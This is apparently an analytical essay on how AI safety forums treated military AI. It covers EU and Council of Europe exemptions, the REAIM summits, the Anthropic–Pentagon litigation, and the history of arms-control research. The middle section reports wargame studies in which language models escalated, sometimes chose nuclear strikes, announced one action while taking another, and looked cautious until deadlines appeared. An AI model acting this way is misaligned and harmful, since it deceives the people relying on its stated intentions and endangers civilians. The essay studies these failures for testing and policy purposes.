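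Legal competence doesn't fully explain the EU's exemption. The abstract of Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* describes it as contrary to earlier EU case law, so governments seem to have excluded more than the courts had allowed. The exemption is also older than the current generation of models. ECNL (2022), a European group that works on law and civil society, analysed the reasons Slovenia gave for a military exclusion when it chaired the EU Council in 2021, and negotiators kept the idea after ChatGPT was released.

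The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes defence altogether, but lets each state choose whether to apply it to national security. A state that chooses not to must still respect its human rights obligations and democratic processes. The convention still covers a system with both civil and security uses when it is used for civil purposes. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exemption a blanket one. A state that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to describe a surveillance tool as a national security system.

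None of this explains the summits, since the leaders who met at Bletchley and Seoul control armies and could have discussed any subject they chose. Anthony Aguirre's explanation, that civilian bodies avoid military matters to make agreement easier, fits the summits better. The institutes may avoid these matters for a more mundane reason, since Britain placed its institute under the science ministry and the United States put its own in a standards agency within the Commerce Department.

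Accounts differ on who decided the scope of the International AI Safety Report. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says an advisory panel, most of whose members represent governments, shapes it. Bengio and colleagues say the panel gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the content. The writers narrowed the subject in 2026 after what Bengio calls extensive consultation. If they did have full discretion, the AI safety field is partly responsible for leaving out military use.

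### REAIM, the forum for military AI

The "other fora" were the CCW and a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which deal with all military uses of AI. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley.

| Summit | Document | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
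| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Most of these figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The number of signatories at A Coruña grew after the meeting. A Reuters story in Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. The Reuters story also leaves China out of the earlier agreements, but it covers both summits in one sentence, so RSIS's year-by-year account is more reliable.

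None of the documents is binding. The 2024 blueprint covered risk assessments, human control and confidence-building measures. According to NDTV's *South Korea Summit Announces 'Blueprint' For Using AI In The Military*, it also included the need to keep terrorists from using AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction and to keep humans involved in any use of nuclear weapons. The 2026 document has 20 principles, in which states affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and undertake to set clear chains of command, test systems thoroughly, train the people who use them, and share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security".

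In September 2025, an expert commission attached to the summits made five main recommendations. RSIS found that the 2026 document took up two of them. States left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, a permanent body for dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS wasn't surprised that they left out the nuclear agreement. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state had either voted against a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained.

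Support for REAIM has fallen for several reasons. The hosts postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026 (SIPRI), and RSIS thinks the forum lost momentum in the meantime. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS doesn't think a rival process at the UN drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. Nobody has announced a fourth summit.

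Two weeks after A Coruña, 87 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention war. Of these, 39 also endorsed the A Coruña text. The other 48 include the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and Iran. This would be expected if leaving out war makes agreement easier, but it does not prove it. Some of the 48 may not have gone to Spain, and the New Delhi text was also easy to sign because in it governments mostly "take note" of voluntary schemes.

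### What counting papers and signatures would miss

Scope statements record what officials were willing to write down. Counting AI safety papers by topic would better reflect what researchers choose to study, but the result would depend heavily on how the papers were sorted. For example, most people would classify a paper on image recognition failures in unfamiliar conditions as robustness research, though the same kind of failure could make a loitering weapon attack an ambulance. Counting only papers about war would leave that paper out, while counting every paper relevant to war would include much of machine learning. Neither count would include classified work.

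The count also depends on where one searches. SIPRI and UNIDIR publish reports for diplomats, so a search limited to machine-learning conferences would miss them. A search for "AI safety" would find the 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which lists the phrase as a keyword, but could miss similar work without that label. A low count could therefore mean that the field neglected war, or that people who studied war did not call their work AI safety.

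The Future of Life Institute's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons cannot show what proportion of AI researchers oppose such weapons, because its signers chose themselves and nobody recorded who read it and declined. A survey of a random sample could, if it asked separately about weapons, targeting software and logistics, since a researcher might refuse to work on a missile but be happy to improve an army's supply chain. Even a large majority against military work would not show that the field had studied its dangers, and some researchers might avoid the subject because they object to such work.

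### Division of labour, and what fell between the forums

Governments may have left military AI out of the safety summits because they had divided the work, discussing civil AI there and military AI at REAIM and in Geneva. Many of the same governments are involved in both the civil and military efforts, which fits this explanation. Of the 28 countries represented at Bletchley, 18 are on Spain's list of states that endorsed the 2026 REAIM document. South Korea hosted the AI safety summit in May 2024 and the REAIM summit four months later.

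On 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, France's defence ministry held separate "Military Talks" at the École Militaire, according to HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who co-wrote UNIDIR's 2025 road map on military AI, moderated a panel there. Governments were evidently thinking about AI in war, so the critics' word "silent" describes the safety summits' texts much better than the states that signed them.

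But this division of labour can leave some military uses uncovered. For example, an army might buy a commercial language model to help intelligence officers sort reports and suggest targets, with an officer approving each strike. The safety summits were set up to deal with public and commercial systems, and the organisers of the Paris summit excluded military uses from the agenda. The EU's AI Act does not apply to exclusively military use. The Geneva talks do not cover models that only advise an officer.

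REAIM does cover military use. Under its 2026 principles, armies should assess the risks, test the model and train their staff. But the principles are voluntary, each state carries out its own tests, and states decided against even a central network of experts. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies and two of the strongest armies, did not endorse the principles.

The safety institutes had staff who could test such a model, but they had little or no military remit, and their published priorities focused on criminals, terrorists and systems that escape control. The forum that did have a military remit had no testers. The assumption that someone else was dealing with the problem is clearest on the safety side, where the 2024 and 2025 reports cited "other fora" as their reason for leaving out military uses. In practice, testing fell to the army that bought the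 model and the company that sold it.

The separation between AI safety and military use has begun to weaken in Britain. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a statement to Parliament, he called national security a continuing "driving principle" of the government's approach to AI. The institute also partnered with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took this as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence, and warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

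## Language models in military use: experiments and company limits

Outsiders can test commercial language models, which they could not do with Lavender. These programs, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Armies wanted them too. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense was evaluating five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. An Air Force colonel on that project thought the military could deploy one "in the very near term".

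### Eight countries run by one model

Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. Each country was named after a colour and had a short history based on a real state. Some wanted to change the world order and others wanted to keep it. In each simulation, one model ran all eight countries. The researchers compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

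Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented a day. On every turn the model wrote private reasoning for each country and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, which only countries with nuclear weapons could launch. Another model, always GPT-3.5, described the consequences, which were included in the next day's prompts. The simulations started with no prior event, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack. The researchers ran each of the fifteen combinations of five models and three openings repeatedly, because a model's answers vary. They then scored the severity of the actions.

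All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even from the neutral opening. Countries built up their arms against each other, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. The models' written reasons included deterrence and the advantage of striking first.

Earlier research on wargames had found something similar. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that games relying heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use than games between people. Emery suspected that the programs left out harms of war that are hard to count, and that human players are more careful when they feel how serious a decision is.

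Some features of the experiment limit what it shows. The same model ran all eight countries, so they shared its bad habits, and none was run by a more cautious model. An older model narrated events in the simulated world. No people played the same game, so the results do not show whether a human cabinet would have done better. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, but a model trained on many thrillers and histories of war may still continue the scenario as if it were writing one. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts probably affected the models' behaviour, and warn against treating the results as a forecast of how such systems would act in general.

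*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) made two simple, non-technical changes to the design of an earlier wargame study and substantially reduced escalation. The paper treats this as a reason not to restrict the use of language models in national security. The result is useful to an army that wants a less escalatory adviser. It also supports the caution of Rivera's team, because if small changes by the user can reduce escalation, other small changes can presumably increase it, and hurried staff officers will not all write the same prompt.

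### The same crisis for experts and models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added the missing human players. In teams, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and OpenAI's models simulated the decisions of such teams in separate runs. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, worked on both this study and the Rivera experiment.

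The models and the experts broadly agreed on how to respond, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' responses. They were also bad at playing particular people. Their decisions did not change significantly when the researchers told them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. When a model wrote out the players' discussion before deciding, the players agreed with each other far too readily.

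The broad agreement matters as much as the differences. It suggests that a model can produce a plausible staff recommendation most of the time, which makes automation bias more likely, since an officer who has seen ten sensible recommendations will look less closely at the eleventh. The insensitivity to character matters for anyone who wants to rehearse against a simulated adversary, because they need to know what that particular adversary would do, and these models simulated much the same adversary each time.

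### Nuclear crises between rival models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. One power had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

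On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The actions came from a 30-step version of the "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. The steps ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only their descriptions, not their order. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

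The models often announced one thing and did another. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they secured compliance. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible, the opposite of what deterrence is supposed to achieve. The taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, although full-scale nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal; at most, they reduced the level of violence.

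Payne's most useful finding for testers is that deadlines changed how the models behaved. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against rivals, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. In games without a deadline, Claude won every time and GPT-5.2 never did. With a deadline, Claude's win rate fell to 33 per cent and GPT-5.2's rose to 75 per cent. GPT-5.2 had looked passive in the open-ended games, but it was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. An army that had tested it only on open-ended crises would have thought it a cautious adviser. This is distributional shift, the failure that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot and UNIDIR with an ambulance.

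These results come from a small number of games. Claude and GPT-5.2 met only six times, and Claude won the three open-ended games and lost the three with deadlines. If every game had been a coin toss, there would still have been a one in 32 chance of one model winning all the open-ended games and the other winning all the games with deadlines. The scenarios also differed in more than their time limits. The shift is probably real, but percentages based on four or eight games are poor estimates of how often it would happen.

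Payne also interprets the models' written reasoning as evidence that they understand their opponents' beliefs and know their own limits. His design cannot confirm this, because a model may write a rationale that had little to do with its choice. He lists that possibility among the questions the study was meant to examine. The game record shows the gap between what a model announced and what it did, so readers can check it without interpreting the model's reasoning.

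Payne criticises earlier studies for typically using single decisions or simplified pay-offs. This is unfair to Rivera's team, whose simulations lasted 14 turns with a running history. Payne's own tournament gives players too little reason to compromise. Every game produced a winner, and 18 of the 21 ended in a knockout. In a real crisis, two governments can often settle for a result that neither likes, as the Americans and Soviets did over Cuba in 1962.

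*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which appeared in August 2026, extended the subject beyond escalation to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. It cites Lamparth's and Payne's studies alongside the traditional literature on deterrence and the nuclear taboo, so by 2026 the two kinds of research were linked at least by citation.

### From the game to the command post

In all these experiments the model made the decisions. Rivera and colleagues thought armies were more likely to use models as advisers, and they feared that overloaded officers would follow the advice with little thought, leaving the model in charge in practice. None of the experiments tested whether officers would do this. Lamparth and colleagues compared teams of experts against models, but they did not compare teams advised by a model with teams without one. Such an experiment would be much closer to real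 command, and it would be cheap compared with the contracts armies have signed.

The games also leave out most of what a headquarters does. Real commanders receive late and contradictory reports, consult lawyers and allies, and can ask for more time. A language model in a headquarters mostly summarises, translates and searches. Escalation scores don't measure its most likely failure, which is a wrong detail in a summary that someone then relies on.

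The experiments' findings are more limited but still valuable. They show that models differ from each other, that behaviour in one type of crisis is a poor guide to behaviour in another, and that a model can recommend nuclear use in a fluent and reasonable tone. An army could use the same method to reject a model, since one bad result in a plausible scenario is enough, but it would be much harder to approve a model this way.

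### Khlaaf and Myers West on thresholds

In their 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that engineers inherited the idea of an acceptable level of risk from the first analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War, but that nobody has agreed on such a level for AI. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead set their own tolerances, justifying them by pointing to an arms race and to speculative existential risks. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They think it leads armies to adopt AI faster and with weaker evidence than they would accept for any other critical equipment.

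If a model plays 21 independent games without launching an unprovoked nuclear attack, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 13 per cent. In general, they need roughly 3/*p* clean runs to show at that confidence level that the failure rate is below *p*. The strictest grade on the scale that safety engineers use for protective functions requires a failure rate below one in ten thousand. Showing that a model meets it would take about 30,000 clean runs in conditions like those of actual use. No published experiment on language models in war comes close to this.

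But alignment researchers can fairly reply that the engineering method works for a function someone can specify, such as shutting a valve when the pressure reaches a set level. Everyone can then agree on what counts as a failure and how often the function is needed. Nobody can list the questions a general-purpose model will face in a headquarters, and experts disagree about which answers to a crisis are failures. The tools that Khlaaf and Myers West find too loose, such as adversarial testing and the study of whether a model deceives, were developed for problems of this kind. A strict reading of defence standards would keep language models out of critical tasks. That may well be the right outcome, but it would not help anyone find out what these models do, and armies have a record of fielding systems that failed their tests.

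Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blame technologists for lowering the standard. In the winter of 2025–26, however, an AI company told the Pentagon that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded that the company drop its restriction on that use. This does not refute Khlaaf and Myers West's broader argument, because the company had already accepted many other military uses without publishing failure rates for them.

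### Regulating what a weapon does

In a 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and their co-authors mainly criticize existing rules for treating a weapon with a neural network like any other autonomous weapon, although it fails in different ways. Such a weapon may become unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, escalate in ways no one anticipated, and gradually weaken human oversight.

Their definition therefore covers systems that need machine learning and use it in decisions about lethal force, which includes Lavender but not a mine. They argue that because the definition depends on technical behaviour, AI researchers have to take part at every stage, from drafting the rules to checking compliance. They add that researchers have their own interest in taking part, because governments may restrict publication and international collaboration if they come to see machine learning mainly as a weapons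 technology.

The definition fills a gap in the Geneva talks, but it would be difficult to enforce. An inspector who examines a drone cannot easily tell whether it would still work without its neural network, and a manufacturer could add a simple backup mode so that the network no longer counts as necessary. The category is also very wide. A model that summarises intercepted messages contributes to a later strike, and if that is enough to include it, most of the software in a modern headquarters would need special oversight. Regulators would have to distinguish advice from background information, and people would argue about that distinction just as they have argued about "autonomy".

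The call for researchers to take part also faces a practical objection. Most researchers with access to the systems work for the companies that sell them. When one of those companies gave the Pentagon technical advice about what its model should not do, officials took it as an attempt to control military decisions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could answer that this is why the advice should come through regulation instead of a supplier's contract.

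### From bans to contracts

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when The Intercept reported that the company had deleted the phrase. OpenAI kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work, such as a project with DARPA on securing software, fitted its mission. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril on defence against drones. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles to remove a promise not to build weapons.

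Several former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic as a safety-focused company, but it did not start with a ban of this kind. American defence and intelligence agencies began using its model Claude in 2024. In mid-2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept later sued for the records, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the military and all four companies.

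Within about eighteen months, the leading American AI companies went from various degrees of reluctance to do military work to competing for the same customer. This weakened the bargaining position of any company that wanted to keep a limit, because the customer could go elsewhere.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the case. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Its usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare" throughout. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could neither see nor block the Pentagon's requests to the model.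 With the limits in place, the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, in a section of his memorandum where he also dismissed "utopian idealism".

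Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in a long email exchange with the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael. He argued that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He said the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the military. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

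Michael, by contrast, said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and wrote that this raised the concern that the company might make its software stop working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later appeal ruling, media reports in the court record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before it took any action that the company had no objection to that use. Lin found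 no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

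At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told everyone who did business with the military to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater".

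Michael wrote the four-page justification on 2 March, after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Two laws and two answers

There were two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently.

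| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | The list also includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
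| Position in late November | In effect | In effect, with a request for rehearing |

In California, Lin had provisionally blocked the measures in March. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a post on a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, reproduced that decision in full. It opens with the judge's summary of the public question, whether a supplier may insist that the government not use its product for purposes the supplier considers unsafe. In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. She pointed out that the government had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before treating it as a threat. The government had also later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. Lin accepted that the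 Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

The government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic had a secret way into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit (2026) had refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect how its models worked before or after delivery. At the hearing on 19 May, the judges pressed both sides on the model's black-box nature, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

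Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered that no remote switch was necessary, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

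The majority's reasoning could have consequences well beyond this contract. Technical alignment consists largely of training a model to do some things and refuse others. If a developer's influence over the next version counts as a risk of manipulation, a company that trains its model to decline a military task has the same problem as one that writes the limit into a contract. A cautious supplier could easily conclude that alignment training is itself a security risk, although the majority did not say so and was ruling on a company already in a dispute with its customer.

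The two rulings do not formally contradict each other, because the appeal judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. By the autumn, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, but its wider attempt to cut the company off from the federal government and defence contractors had failed in court. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were already deploying advanced models tuned for military use.

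On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). News organisations had reported no decision by early December 2026, so the exclusion remained in force. Anthropic kept its limits as policy, but they no longer applied to the classified work that had moved to other suppliers.

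### What the company's limits could and could not do

The Pentagon had a serious argument that in a democracy, elected officials and the commanders who answer to them should decide how to fight, within the law. If every supplier set its own rules for military use, a commander's options would depend on the views of several chief executives, who could change their minds. Hegseth's demand did not itself authorise autonomous weapons, since Directive 3000.09 still required senior officials to review certain systems.

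Anthropic's best reply relied on its knowledge of its model rather than any claim to authority over the military. Aircraft makers set limits on how fast and how high a plane may fly, and air forces don't see this as an attempt to command them. Similarly, a developer that believes its model will fail at a task should say so and may decline to sell it for that task. But aircraft makers support their limits with test data. In the court's account, Amodei referred to edge cases and failure modes without giving an error rate. The public therefore cannot tell whether Claude would misidentify one target in five or one in five thousand, or whether a soldier would do better.

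The limit was also narrow. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers roughly the weapons that diplomats discuss in Geneva. It would seem to permit a model that sorts intelligence and ranks possible targets for an officer to approve. Khlaaf's criticism of the distinction between such models and autonomous weapons applies to a company's contract as much as to a treaty.

### Who was doing the work

The experiments came partly from people with a background in AI safety. Gabriel Mukobi, who co-led the Rivera study, had run a student group on AI alignment at Stanford. Schneider contributed knowledge of wargames, and Payne is a scholar of strategy whose paper lists "AI safety" among its keywords. Simmons-Edler's group consists of machine-learning researchers writing with a military academic, and Khlaaf is a safety engineer. So technical researchers have engaged with military AI since 2024, but in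 small mixed teams, and only some of these researchers came from alignment.

Amodei is hard to classify as either a researcher or a company representative. He was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which in 2016 left weapons to others. Ten years later he was arguing with the Pentagon about weapons, on grounds of reliability that his paper had helped to define. He also headed a company with a contract of up to $200 million, so his interests in the dispute were not purely scientific. Hegseth blamed the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" for the company's stance. Within two years, the AI safety field was accused both of ignoring war and of interfering in it.

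Once the dispute reached court, lawyers and advocacy groups took over. The docket reproduced in the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists twelve outside briefs from March 2026, all supporting Anthropic. They came from retired officers and former security officials, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, former judges, Catholic theologians, investors and policy writers, among others. One came from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity and may have included alignment researchers. None came from SIPRI, UNIDIR, the Red Cross or the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, although the case centered on a company's own version of the rule they had sought for over a decade. The two courts had to rule on speech, notice and the meaning of "manipulate", but not on whether Claude was too unreliable to fire a weapon on its own. Nobody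 has published an experiment that would answer that question.

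## Where the early research came from

Part of the criticism of the AI safety field is that institutions in Geneva, or outside English-speaking countries, led the study of military AI. Who led depends on whether "led" means publishing first, doing the most detailed technical work, bringing governments together, paying for the research, or putting governments under pressure.

### The committee of 2009

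According to *Armed military robots* (2013), by Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, American military road maps had included robots that choose their own targets since the early 2000s, but governments had not discussed them with one another. In September 2009 four academics worried about this met in Sheffield, England, one of them remotely, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They were Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield; Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund in Germany; Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York; and Robert Sparrow, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia.

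ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) urged governments to start discussing arms control for military robots. It proposed banning armed autonomous machines, nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles and robot weapons in space, and limiting the range and weapons of remotely controlled machines. It also raised the possibility that robots make wars easier to start, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024.

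A year later the committee held a workshop in Berlin, with money from the German Foundation for Peace Research and a British charity, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. Richard Moyes of Article 36 contacted the founders early on. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch also approached them to discuss how their worries related to the laws of war, and nine months later it published *Losing Humanity*.

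On 18 May 2014, two days after the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons, Sharkey announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (2014) that the committee had achieved the first part of its aim, an international discussion. The committee deserves some of the credit, since it had raised the subject three years before Human Rights Watch and then helped to found the campaign. But four academics could not have put the subject on the CCW's agenda without a much larger organisation that knew how to lobby governments.

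In 2016, the Geneva institute UNIDIR took its working definition of an autonomous weapon from the founders' 2013 editorial. That definition closely resembles the Pentagon's of November 2012, so UNIDIR's English-language wording may have originated in Washington.

### Twelve works and who paid for them

The table lists twelve works that started or shaped the debate, from SIPRI's 1987 book to *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021). The fourth column gives the authors' nationalities or the countries where they had worked. A dash marks missing information.

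| Year | Work | Seat | Authors' countries | Language | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | SIPRI, *Arms and Artificial Intelligence* | Stockholm | Six, including the Soviet Union | English | – |
| 2009 | ICRAC, mission statement | Sheffield | Germany, United States, Britain, Australia | English | – |
| 2012 | Human Rights Watch, *Losing Humanity* | New York | United States | English | Private donors |
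| 2012 | Pentagon, Directive 3000.09 | Washington | United States | English | US government |
| 2013 | Article 36, *Killer Robots* | Britain | Britain | English | – |
| 2013 | Christof Heyns, report to the Human Rights Council | Geneva | South Africa | Six UN languages | United Nations |
| 2014 | UNIDIR, *Framing Discussions* | Geneva | – | English | – |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, open letter | United States | Many | English | Private donors |
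| 2016 | UNIDIR, paper on accidents | Geneva | – | English | Canada, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands |
| 2017 | Boulanin and Verbruggen, survey of autonomy | Stockholm | France, Sweden, Netherlands | English | Germany, Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland |
| 2020 | SIPRI and the Red Cross, *Limits on Autonomy* | Stockholm and Geneva | France, Sweden, Britain, Australia | English | – |
| 2021 | Persi Paoli and colleagues, exercises | Geneva | Italy, India | English | Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, Microsoft |

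Four of the six works from before 2014 came from Britain or the United States, while five of the six since then came from Geneva or Stockholm. SIPRI in Stockholm produced the earliest book on AI in war, and academics and campaigners based mostly in English-speaking countries were the first to write about killer robots as an arms-control problem. Geneva's institutions came later, with UNIDIR taking up the subject in 2013, the year the campaign began. All twelve works appeared in English, partly because they were chosen from what later authors cite in English, which rarely includes untranslated work.

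SIPRI in Stockholm and UNIDIR in Geneva have a stronger claim on technical depth. SIPRI's 2017 survey describes existing weapons in more detail than anything else in the table, and UNIDIR's 2016 paper is the most thorough on how they might fail. But both drew heavily on American research into accidents and neural networks. UNIDIR based its diagram of failures on a meeting of 14 experts, including the Americans Paul Scharre and Wendell Wallach. The two institutes led in applying such research to weapons, but AI researchers were ahead of them in finding out how machine learning goes wrong.

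European governments paid for much of the work. Publishers name several funders for three of the works. Germany and the Netherlands contributed to all three, and Switzerland to two. None of the seven governments named in those works was among the 30 states that supported a ban by March 2020. They were paying to understand the weapons and help the talks along, which is a different aim from the campaign's. Microsoft also supported the technology programme at UNIDIR in Geneva.

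### Who met in Geneva

Geneva's clearest lead was as a meeting place. Wareham describes the session held there from 13 to 16 May 2014 as the first multilateral meeting on fully autonomous weapons. States had already debated Heyns's report at the Human Rights Council, also in Geneva, a year earlier.

UNIDIR also sought out people who seldom attended these discussions. Between September 2020 and June 2021 it ran six regional exercises, one of them in French, with 198 military, legal and technical experts from 75 countries. The experts considered four attacks in an imaginary land war between two states. The attacks differed in whether the target moved, whether it had people inside, whether the attacker knew where it was, and how much danger civilians faced. For each step, from finding the target to assessing the damage, the experts chose between direct human control, a human in the loop, a human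 on the loop, and no supervision.

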